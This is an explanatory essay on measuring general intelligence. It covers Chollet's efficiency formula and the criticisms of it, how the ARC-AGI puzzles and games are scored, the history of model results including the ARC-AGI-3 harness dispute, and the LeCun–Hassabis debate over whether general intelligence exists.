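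Priors are the share of the solution that the learner already has at the start:

priors = [H(solution) − H(solution | starting state)] / H(solution)

Experience is the share that the training data add. At each step, one works out how much the new data shorten the program still needed, given what the learner knows at that point:

experience = sum over steps of [H(solution | current state) − H(solution | current state, new data)] / H(solution)

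Only information relevant to the task counts towards a system's priors or experience. An encyclopaedia in a system's memory adds nothing to its priors for StarCraft unless it contains something that helps in the game. Repeating an example the system has already absorbed does not increase its experience.

The formula for intelligence combines these quantities:

intelligence = average over tasks in the scope of [ weight × threshold × sum over curricula of ( probability × difficulty / (priors + experience) ) ]

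The sum includes only curricula that bring the learner to the threshold, with each curriculum's contribution multiplied by its probability. A learner that never reaches the threshold therefore scores zero on that task. The weight expresses how much skill at one task matters compared with another. Chollet also gives a version that uses the highest skill the learner can reach instead of a fixed threshold.

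Suppose there is one task with one curriculum, and the weight, threshold and probability are all 1. The solution needs 1,000 bits, of which 400 remain to be found after the best training solution, so the difficulty is 0.4. Two learners reach the threshold, and each receives 300 relevant bits in training, so their experience is 0.3. The first began with 100 bits of the solution, so its priors are 0.1 and it scores 0.4 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.0. The second began with 600 bits, so its priors are 0.6 and it scores 0.4 / (0.6 + 0.3) = 0.44. They are equally skilled, but the first scores more than twice as high because it started with less. The scale has no upper limit, so a score of 1.0 has no special meaning.

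This calculation gives both learners the same difficulty, which is correct only if neither started with any of the 400 missing bits. If the second learner's developers had anticipated the evaluation and built in 300 of those bits, its difficulty would be 0.1 and its score would fall to 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.11.

The formula measures only how efficiently a learner uses information. Chollet notes that for some purposes one might also want to count computing time, energy or the risks the learner takes while experimenting.

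### Quantities that nobody can compute

In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, Yuri Gurevich finds the mathematics unconvincing. No program can compute H for every string, or even estimate it to within a fixed margin of error. A file compressor gives an upper limit on H, because the compressed file and the program that unpacks it together reproduce the original. But all three of Chollet's quantities are fractions, and upper limits on the numerator and denominator do not determine a fraction's value.

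Gurevich also objects that the difficulty depends on the programming language. The length of the shortest program varies between languages, though for any two general-purpose languages the difference never exceeds a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator between them. Theorists usually ignore this amount, but it can greatly change a ratio. If 1 bit is missing from a solution of 100 bits, the difficulty is 0.01. In a language that makes every program a million bits longer, the difficulty of the same task is 1,000,001 / 1,000,100, or almost 1. This example is artificial, and a tester could fix a sensible language in advance, but the difficulty would still depend on that choice as well as the task.

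The sum of priors and experience raises a further problem. A program that makes no random choices cannot produce information that was absent from its inputs. If such a learner finds the shortest solution, nearly all of that solution must have come from its starting state or its data, so its priors and experience add up to at least about 1. A sum of 0.4, as in the toy case, is possible only if the learner finds a different program that also passes, or makes some very lucky guesses.

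Chollet presents the formula's main value as a change in how researchers think about evaluation, so these objections don't defeat it as they would if people were supposed to calculate scores with it. Gurevich accepts that the mathematics can serve as inspiration but doubts that Chollet's approach depends on it. Instead of exact calculation, Chollet offers rules for designing tests. A test should use tasks that the developers have not seen, state which priors it assumes and limit the training data, so that nobody can raise a score by generating endless practice examples. He designed the ARC puzzles to follow these rules. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* replaces the uncomputable difficulty with the number and choice of rules that researchers kept out of training. This works only in artificial worlds whose rules the researchers wrote themselves.

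### Counting what a model already knows

The formula requires a starting point, and a language model has at least two candidates. Before pretraining, its parameters are random numbers and its priors are close to zero. When a user types a question, its priors include what it learned from the internet. The choice has little effect on the sum of priors and experience. If pretraining supplies 800 bits of a 1,000-bit solution and the user's prompt supplies the other 200, the sum is 1.0, the whole solution, from either starting point. The choice can change the difficulty, though, so a fair comparison needs equivalent starting points. Finding the figure of 800 is much harder than choosing a starting point, because it requires working out how much trillions of words reveal about one particular task.

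Comparisons of learning efficiency between people and AI usually rely on crude counts of words or training data. A 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while a leading language model trains on tens of trillions of tokens, at least 100,000 times as many. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that most of this apparent gap comes from unfair comparisons. The child also learns from sight, touch and movement, and begins with what evolution has provided. A teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours draws on nearly two decades of earlier learning.

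Rachit Dubey and colleagues showed in 2018 how much people rely on such preparation. They altered a simple video game so that familiar cues no longer helped, for instance by turning recognisable objects into plain blocks and disguising which surfaces a player could stand on. When they masked the main visual cues together, people took over twenty minutes to finish instead of under two. Hiding what the objects were or how they could be used made little difference to a learning program, which had never relied on those cues. The experiment supports Chollet's view that comparisons must control for priors, but it does not show how much of the human advantage would remain if they did.

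Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that much of the gap would remain after a fair accounting. In a reply to the essay, he argues that no known general learning method could spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with books and videos, and then learn to drive a car in thirty hours. He also doubts that rich sensory data explain human learning, because people born blind are just as capable in general, even though over 99% of the sensory data reaching a sighted person's brain is visual. The essay's author gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing method could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Nobody has run either experiment, so the size of the remaining gap is unknown.

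Chollet proposes building tests on knowledge that all people share. Psychologists call this core knowledge, and it includes the ideas that the world consists of distinct objects and that some of them pursue goals, as well as elementary concepts of number and geometry. A test that requires nothing else gives no advantage to a person who has read more books. However, this controls only what the test requires. A model that has practised on thousands of similar puzzles still brings more than core knowledge to the test, and its score alone is not enough to tell whether it has done so.

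*Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022), a reader's blog post, expresses doubt that human minds work with priors at all and calls a prior an awkward summary of what someone believes. The formula measures priors only by how much shorter the missing part of a solution becomes when one has the whole starting state, so it doesn't require minds to store priors as separate items.

### General for whom?

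Chollet uses "general" to mean able to learn across the range of tasks that people can learn, and ARC Prize accordingly defines AGI as a system that matches human learning efficiency. Chollet does not claim to measure intelligence in every possible world, whereas Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's universal intelligence covers all computable environments.

Chollet restricts the scope in this way because he regards human intelligence as specialised too. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points but very bad at finding the longest one, though a computer can treat the two problems in much the same way. He compares general intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person tends to do well at many sports, but all of them suit the human body and conditions on Earth.

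This restriction makes the definition usable but builds human interests into it. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Joseph Chen (2026) considers the definition somewhat anthropocentric. Chollet would accept that description, since he argues that researchers should measure progress towards a human-like form of intelligence. A system that quickly learned to handle problems no person can understand might get no credit for it, because those problems would be outside the definition's scope.

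Even within a human scope, someone has to choose the tasks and their weights, and the choice can decide which system scores higher. The formula doesn't determine which weighting is right. Suppose one learner scores 1.0 on a language task and 0.4 on a spatial task, while another scores 0.5 and 0.8. With equal weights, the first learner wins by 0.70 to 0.65. If the tester doubles the weight of the spatial task, the second wins by 1.05 to 0.90.

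There may also be no single ability for the average to measure. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* points out that people learn efficiently when they learn to drive, work out the rule of an ARC puzzle, settle into a new job or find the trick in a hard mathematical problem. It raises the question of whether these are all basically the same skill. If they are not, a single score could hide the fact that a system learns puzzles quickly but jobs slowly.

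### Does it matter how cheaply a system learned?

Some critics deny that intelligence requires learning. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) describes a hypothetical language model that reliably answers one kind of problem. Its developers then fix its parameters and remove all randomness, so that it can no longer learn. The paper's definition still counts the model as intelligent within its domain, and treats the learning efficiency that Chollet emphasises as an important but separate dimension. Chollet would class the frozen model as a product of intelligence. *Deep Learning with Python* compares a trained network to a thermostat or a list-sorting program, which carries out behaviour that something else devised. The two sides can agree on everything the frozen model does and still disagree about what the word "intelligence" should describe.

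In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) judge general intelligence by what a system can do, as people usually judge it in one another. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three levels of evidence, from lowest to highest: adequate conversation; expert work, such as gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields; and revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen, Belkin and colleagues hold that leading language models already meet the lower two. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of such claims, replies in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that success on benchmarks does not entail general intelligence. ARC Prize similarly calls the automation of most economically valuable work a useful goal but an incorrect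 measure of intelligence.

Success at a wide range of tasks is better evidence of generalisation than success at one game. AlphaStar's developers knew in advance that it would play StarCraft, so they could prepare it for that game. It is harder to prepare a model for thousands of tasks that users choose later. Success at those tasks is still indirect evidence, because developers prepare their models for many of them too.

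Joseph Chen argues that the definition also conflicts with ordinary usage. Children learn better than adults in many studies, so the definition would imply that human intelligence declines with age. This objection depends on which tasks are in scope, since adults learn some things faster than children do. However, the formula counts an adult's greater relevant knowledge against the adult, as priors if the tester starts counting in adulthood and as experience if the tester starts at birth. Chen also says that the definition assumes unlimited data, but this misreads Chollet, who objects that unlimited data can produce skill and whose formula penalises it. A further objection is that learning curves can cross. One student may learn quickly up to 90% mastery and then slow down, while another starts slowly and overtakes the first near the end. Chollet's formula can handle this because it compares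 learners at a stated threshold, but their order may change with the threshold, so the choice of threshold also has to be defended.

Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, asked Gurevich what real phenomenon Chollet's model corresponds to. Valiant thinks "intelligence" is too broad for any formal model to match, and that a model has to identify something important that it does capture. Chollet's definition arguably meets this requirement, because people differ from lookup tables in how much they can do with little information, and a test score alone does not measure that difference. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compares Chollet's approach with one that grades a system's performance and another that grades its profile of mental abilities, and concludes that the three measure different quantities. A company that wants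 software for a fixed job can reasonably ignore how much data the software's developers used. If the job will change unpredictably, the company also needs to know how much new data and instruction the system will require each time.

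## What did the ARC puzzles and games show?

François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with his 2019 paper to test how well a system learns from very little information. ARC Prize now calls this first set ARC-AGI-1 and has released two harder successors, ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The best AI systems once failed almost completely on each version and now score above 95% on all three. Some of this progress comes from better learning and some from practice on similar puzzles. On ARC-AGI-3, the score also depends heavily on the software around the model.

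### A grid puzzle, step by step

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the input grid into the output grid in every pair, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new input. Suppose the first input is a black grid with the blue outline of a rectangle and a single red cell off to one side. In the output, the inside of the rectangle is red. In the second pair, the single cell is green, and the inside of the rectangle turns green.

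A solver can begin by noting that only the cells inside the outline changed. After the first pair, the rule could be to fill the shape with red or with the colour of the loose cell. The second pair rules out always using red. The test input might contain an L-shaped outline and a yellow cell, so the solver has to fill the L with yellow, although no example included that shape or colour. The answer counts only if every cell is right, and standard scoring allows two attempts.

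This rule requires only the ideas of an object and of inside and outside, which belong to the core knowledge that Chollet wants tests to rely on. Real puzzles have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. Each puzzle has its own rule, so a system can't succeed by memorising the answers to old ones.

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) kept the format but made the rules more complex. The solver may have to apply several rules in sequence or infer what symbols mean. In a harder version of the example, a key in one corner might show which colour goes with which shape, and the rule might apply only to outlines that touch the edge. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds for one from ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

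### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with simple video games in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player has up to seven actions: five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions do not help.

In the game LS20, for example, the player carries a symbol that has to match a target. Touching certain markers rotates the symbol or changes its colour. The player also has limited energy, and each refuelling station works only once. Nobody tells the player these rules. The first level of a game is easy enough to teach the basics, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

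ARC Prize's designers left letters, numbers and recognisable pictures out of the games. They also avoided games that were too similar, using a test that resembles Chollet's use of program length. Two games counted as too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. Anyone can play the 25 public games. Another 110 are private, half for testing commercial models and half for an annual contest. The private games are harder and share few mechanisms with the public ones.

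To set a human standard, ARC Prize paid members of the public to play the games at a testing centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game once, without instructions, and ARC Prize considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means only that some people finished each game. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it, so it leaves out anyone who got stuck. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average tester scored 48%.

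The score depends on how many actions a system takes, including the ones it spends exploring. If the baseline for a level is h actions and the system takes a actions, then

level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

A level that the system does not complete scores zero. Suppose the baseline is 20 actions. A system that takes 20 actions scores 100%, one that takes 40 scores (20/40)² = 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 4%. ARC Prize stops commercial models at five times the baseline, so 4% is about the least that a completed level can earn. A system that needs only 16 actions would score 156% without the cap, and receives 115%. (The technical report's printed formula applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%. However, its text gives 115% as the maximum, and *VISTA* (2026), which uses the official scoring program, squares first.)

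The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice and so on. It cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so a system can't make up for missing the late levels by being very quick on the early ones. In a six-level game the weights add up to 21, so a system that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/21, or 29%. A system can also complete many games and still score low, because finishing all six levels with twice as many actions as the baseline on each one scores 25%.

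### How the scores rose

Ordinary language models made little progress on ARC-AGI-1 for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to a statement by Chollet quoted in Willison (2024). Specialised contest systems did better. The 2020 winner reached about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 a system reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a model's parameters on the example pairs of the puzzle it is about to solve.

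In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, scored 75.7% on the ARC puzzles within a computing limit of $10,000. A version that used 172 times as much computing scored 87.5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes the test set as 100 private puzzles, but OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles.

Scores started low again on ARC-AGI-2. A team from the chip company NVIDIA won the 2025 contest with 24.03%, using a small model they had trained on artificially generated puzzles. ARC Prize put the system's cost at about $0.20 per task. Contest systems have to run offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 contest with 91.25% and that four teams passed 85%, the threshold for the grand prize. Large commercial models had already reached that level, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists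 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 92.5% in July 2026.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July. Later that month Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, which ARC Prize attributed to stronger logical reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one official test and 99.9% in another.

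### Why one model has two scores

The two tests of Astra used different harnesses, the software that stores a model's notes, feeds it observations and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. ARC Prize's Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises long histories so the model can keep using them. The 62.7% run cost about $26,000 and the 99.9% run about $19,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

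| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The Standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal's report of the results that ARC Prize released on 4 December 2026. ARC Prize's own table confirms the 100% and lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The table does not name the harness, but a score so far above 81.2% presumably came from an adapter. The four models score almost the same with adapters, but their scores on the Standard harness differ clearly, and Fable 5.2 has the highest.

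OpenAI had started the argument in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. It pointed out that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI changed both settings to match those in its own products, ChatGPT and Codex. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

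ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard set-up, without company-specific settings, to compare models fairly. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that one point of dispute was whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. If so, the standard set-up did not give the two companies' models equal conditions.

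ARC Prize also objects more broadly that the designers of a harness may do part of the adapting. Before launch, it had researchers build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on other games. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. In another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that such harnesses do not carry over to unfamiliar games, and that scores achieved with them partly measure the intelligence of the people who built them.

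This objection is strong against a harness that contains strategies for particular games, but weak against the Provider Adapter, which stores only what the model itself has observed and worked out. Astra's score of 99.9% therefore shows what the model can learn when it can use its earlier reasoning. The standard score also depends on whether the model recognises what it will need later and writes it down.

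Keeping earlier reasoning mattered more for Astra than reasoning at length before each move. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none". More reasoning did help in the Standard harness, where Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort, lower than at maximum effort. The medium-effort run also cost more, at about $48,000, because Astra needed more moves.

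The Next Web also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the scores come from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. The closest figure for Sol with reasoning preserved is OpenAI's 38.3%, which comes from the easier public games. Astra scored 99.9% on the private games, so the model must have improved a great deal as well as the harness.

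### Writing each game as a program

*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harness that preserves the model's reasoning and also has the model write its current theory of a game as a program that predicts what each action will do. The harness tests the program against every move so far and reports any wrong predictions, which the model tries to correct. The model can then use the program to search for a series of actions that reaches a chosen goal, without using moves in the real game. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time and stops as soon as a prediction fails. In one level of LS20, the program predicted that a key would stay orange, but the key turned blue. The program was missing the rule for a marker that changes colours.

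On the public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in Anthropic's ordinary coding software and 99.2% in Schema. With Schema, it won all 25 games, compared with 14 in the coding software, and used 57% as many actions in total as the human baseline. Zeng and colleagues then removed parts of Schema and tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public games that take people the most actions. The model scored 72.9% with Schema intact, but 58.8% when it had to keep its theory in prose instead of a program.

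The largest drop, to 52.4%, came when plans no longer stopped at the first wrong prediction. Without that stop, the model planned in another level of LS20 as if the refuelling stations were reusable. It carried on for 42 actions after the first wrong prediction, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that leading models can already understand unfamiliar environments but need the right harness to use that ability. Results on public games are weak evidence for this, because anyone who designs a harness can study the games first. ARC Prize never reports scores on public games on its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a harness that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

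The Schema harness also helped on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra won 19 of the 21 public games with Schema and 11 without it. At maximum effort it won 21 with Schema and 19 without, so raising the effort made up for much of what Schema had added.

Whether this counts as generalisation by the model depends on how the work is divided between the model and the harness. Unlike the programmers of the 2003 IQ-test program, Schema's designers supplied only a general procedure for testing theories, and the model had to come up with the theory of each game. Results also depended on the model used. With the same harness, Fable 5 scored 99.2% on the full public set and Opus 4.8 scored 86.1%.

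### Better learning or heavy practice?

ARC Prize believes that the leading models were trained on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not their developers intended it. A developer can ask a model to invent similar puzzles and solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. Repeating this millions of times could cover the range of likely puzzles so densely that a hidden test puzzle would rarely differ much from a training puzzle.

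ARC Prize quotes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on a puzzle in which numbers stood for colours. The model wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which is correct in ARC's colour code, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. This strongly suggests that the training data contained ARC puzzles, but it does not show how much they raised the score.

*Continual-ARC* (2026) partly tests for memorisation by comparing models' scores on public ARC-AGI-1 tasks with their scores on 50 new rules. GLM-5.3 Flash solved 26.5% of the new rules and 26.8% of the public tasks. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, solved 5.5% of the new rules and 8.5% of the public tasks. A model that had mostly memorised the public tasks should show a larger gap. However, *Continual-ARC* selected the new rules to be about as hard for certain other models as the public tasks were, and those models may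 have seen the public tasks too. The comparison also could not detect practice on ARC-like puzzles in general, which would help with both new and old rules.

A correct grid may also come from an incomplete grasp of the rule. In *PotARCin* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 on a low effort setting produced the right grid for 87.6% of the ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles. It passed all five further tests of the same rule, which included defining it, generating examples and working backwards, for only 37.6%. Passing all five is a strict standard. The model passed each individual test between 67% and 91% of the time, and if those passes had been independent, it would have passed all five for only 30% of the puzzles.

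Practice cannot fully explain the results on ARC-AGI-1. The public puzzles had been available since 2019, so GPT-4o's developers could have trained it on them too, yet it scored 5%. According to ARC Prize, even the language models of March 2026 did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 when they had to answer without reasoning first. Reasoning at length before answering was therefore a real advance, even if practice made it more effective on ARC puzzles.

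Practice and problem-solving during the test both contributed to the contest results on ARC-AGI-2. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. Several copies of an open model independently write and test programs that transform the grids, and another component checks and revises their answers. One version also used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts during training. Frieder credits the result to many such choices together rather than to any one of them.

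ARC-AGI-3 gives the best evidence of new learning, because a player has to work out the rules during the game. Frieder's system scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard without training on the test games. It tested ideas with short bursts of actions and saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable code in files. Astra also reduced unfamiliar games to logical rules, and it invented its own shorthand for planning moves. If the private games stayed private, Astra could not have memorised their rules, although practice on other puzzle games may have taught it how to look for them.

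The very low scores at launch probably understated what models could learn. *DiG-bench* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro completed text versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games without being told the rules. The same model had scored 0.40% on the official private games. The private games are harder, and the text versions lost some spatial logic, but part of the original difficulty may have come from reading the grids. ARC Prize denies this, citing the 97.1% that Opus 4.6 achieved with the Duke harness. But that harness let the model process its observations with Python code, which could have made the grids easier to interpret.

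Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels, but this comparison also needs care because ARC Prize paid its testers a bonus for each game they finished, not for using fewer actions. Calculation does not count as an action, so a system can search through thousands of simulated moves without adding to its total. ARC-AGI-3 therefore measures how much interaction a system needs to learn a game, but not how much computing or earlier training it needed.

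### What small models show about data

Several researchers have tackled ARC without a large language model. According to ARC Prize, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, with about seven million parameters, scores around 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports a variant that reaches 50.0% and 8.3%. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and colleagues, learns from a single puzzle at a time, with no earlier training, and solves 20–34% of ARC-AGI-1 and about 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

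In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde explains how such a model can work. Vakde turned each pair of grids into a string of symbols and trained a small network from scratch to predict the next symbol. The training data came from about a thousand puzzles and included the test puzzles' example pairs, but not the test answers. Each puzzle had its own learned label, which let the network apply what it learned from one puzzle to others while keeping each puzzle's rules separate. Training took an hour and a half on one graphics card, and the model scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 test and 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

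These models show that a system can solve many ARC-AGI-1 puzzles without training on internet text. Vakde's small network scored far higher than GPT-4o's 5%, though on a different set of puzzles. In Chollet's terms, it acquired its skill with much less experience than GPT-4o.

Tiny Recursive Model and its variant still get some help from their designers, who train them on altered copies of the puzzles to teach them that certain changes to a grid leave the underlying rule the same. Vakde also notes that every concept in the ARC-AGI-1 test appears somewhere in its training puzzles, so the test mainly requires new combinations of familiar ideas. All of these models do much worse on the more complex puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The networks trained on ARC handle only ARC puzzles, although researchers can train the same kind of network separately on other problems, as *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*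 does for another benchmark.

Their scores also depend on how long they train. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026), in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, varied the amount of training for Tiny Recursive Model and for VARC, which treats the puzzles as images. More training on the test puzzle's examples improved both models in every setting. Earlier training helped Tiny Recursive Model much more than VARC, which remained competitive without any. A higher score may therefore reflect more training rather than a better design.

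Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch did better on ARC-AGI-2, scoring 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard. "From scratch" means only that the model's parameters started out random. Its developers could still have trained it on a huge number of generated puzzles, so the score alone does not show how efficiently it learned.

Built-in knowledge can also replace data. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger present a program with no neural network that searches for short rules using pattern detectors based on core knowledge. It solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. Combined with the 2025 contest winner, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, so the two approaches solved partly different puzzles.

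### The invention gap

ARC Prize is developing ARC-AGI-4 for release in the first quarter of 2027. It targets what the organisers call the "invention gap". According to Faisal, this means tasks that require new ideas as well as the use of known ones. Case and Danger describe its subject as open-ended innovation.

In the first three versions of ARC, a solver has to discover a rule that a designer chose. The rule may be new to the solver, but the designer knows the correct grid or winning position, so a computer can mark the result. A test of invention would need a way to recognise inventions that are good in ways nobody anticipated. Hassabis's proposal to have a system derive general relativity from the knowledge of 1911 avoids this difficulty because physicists have already checked the theory, but it provides only one problem. A benchmark would need many, and problems with known solutions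 would not be a fair test for models that had read about those solutions.

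## What do LeCun and Hassabis disagree about?

Demis Hassabis and Yann LeCun have argued publicly about whether general intelligence exists. Hassabis thinks people have it, and his main evidence is human invention, since brains that evolved for hunting and gathering went on to produce science and aircraft. LeCun thinks human intelligence is highly specialised and only feels general. Much of the argument is about the word "general", but the two also disagree about how far language models can go.

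### The exchange of December 2025

LeCun started the exchange in *EP20* of the podcast The Information Bottleneck, released on 15 December 2025. He was leaving Meta after 12 years to build Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. He argued that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", because people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, and human intelligence is specialised. He called predictions of AGI within a year or two delusional. He also dismissed the idea of reaching superintelligence by training language models on more synthetic data and hiring thousands of people to teach them.

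Hassabis replied on X on 22 December, in a post that The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes. He wrote that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, Legg and Hutter's measure covering all computable environments. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it is learning. But he argued that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and large AI models both approximate such a system. Elon Musk wrote "Demis is right", according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun*.

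LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely semantic, according to Benzinga's summary. He objected to using "general" to mean "human-level", because people are extremely specialised. He conceded that a brain could in theory carry out any computation, but said it is very inefficient at most computations under real limits.

LeCun had held this view for years. While still at Meta, he told an audience in Paris that AGI was "kind of a misnomer", as Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* reports. His team preferred "advanced machine intelligence", or AMI, which they pronounced like the French word for friend.

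He had made much the same case in a 2019 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, part of which appears in AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*. LeCun asked Fridman to imagine cutting a baby's optic nerve, which has about a million fibres, and reconnecting the fibres to the brain in a random order. The brain would receive the same information, but signals from neighbouring points in a scene would arrive far apart in the visual cortex, where cells connect mainly to their neighbours. LeCun predicted that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. He concluded that the brain's wiring is specialised for a world in which nearby points are related.

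### The arguments on each side

LeCun has three main arguments that human intelligence is not general. Hassabis thinks it is general, and his main argument comes from the history of invention.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Chess (LeCun) | A general intelligence would be good at chess. People are bad at it compared with cheap computers. | Human intelligence is not general. |
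| Animal skills (LeCun) | Computers mastered calculus decades ago, but robots still cannot do what any cat can. People find the cat's skills easy and calculus hard, because their ancestors needed the cat's skills to survive. | People are specialised in what evolution required. |
| Blind spots (LeCun) | People judge how general they are by the problems they can think of. They cannot think of problems beyond their comprehension. | People would feel general even if they were highly specialised. |
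| Invention (Hassabis) | Human brains evolved for hunting and gathering. With those brains, people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747. | Human intelligence extends far beyond the problems that shaped it, so it is general. |

People play chess badly by a computer's standards. LeCun says this is because they lack the memory and speed to explore enough of the possible sequences of moves. He is a co-author of *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which applies the point to Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest human player. Programmers can now fairly easily write programs that beat Carlsen, so the paper calls him good at chess only by human standards.

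The chess argument works against the view that a general intelligence must perform almost as well as possible at everything. It is much weaker against Hassabis, who uses "general" to mean able to learn many different things. Carlsen could also learn to drive or speak Portuguese, whereas a chess program can only play chess.

The contrast between animal skills and calculus, known as Moravec's paradox, shows that how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. LeCun adds that people could once make a career of filling in tables of logarithms, which computers now do much better. But people invented logarithms and calculus, which their ancestors had not needed, and many students learn both. The paradox therefore shows that human abilities are uneven, but not that they are limited to what evolution required.

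The argument about blind spots is harder to answer, since nobody can list the problems that people cannot conceive. But it shows only that feeling general is poor evidence of being general. To show that people are specialised, LeCun also needs a reason to believe that such problems exist. In 2019 he gave the example of a gas, which people describe with a few numbers, such as pressure and temperature, while treating the unknown motions of its molecules as heat. He suggested that those motions might contain strong patterns that people cannot perceive. He also argued that the visual cortex can compute only a tiny share of the possible ways to classify its inputs. The patterns in the gas are speculative, and even if they exist, someone could reasonably call people general without expecting them to see every pattern in nature.

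Hassabis in effect treats human history as a test of generalisation, with hunter-gatherer life as the training and modern engineering as the new problems. The 747 is better evidence than chess because people designed chess to suit human minds, while the laws of aerodynamics don't depend on what people find natural. However, no one invented the 747 alone, and its engineers relied on recorded science, tools and one another.

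Tools also complicate LeCun's example of the optic nerve. The child might never see normally, but a scientist with a computer could probably reconstruct the picture by working out which fibres tend to be active together. The verdict depends on whether we test the brain alone or with tools, just as it depends for an AI model on whether we include its harness.

### LeCun's fuller reply

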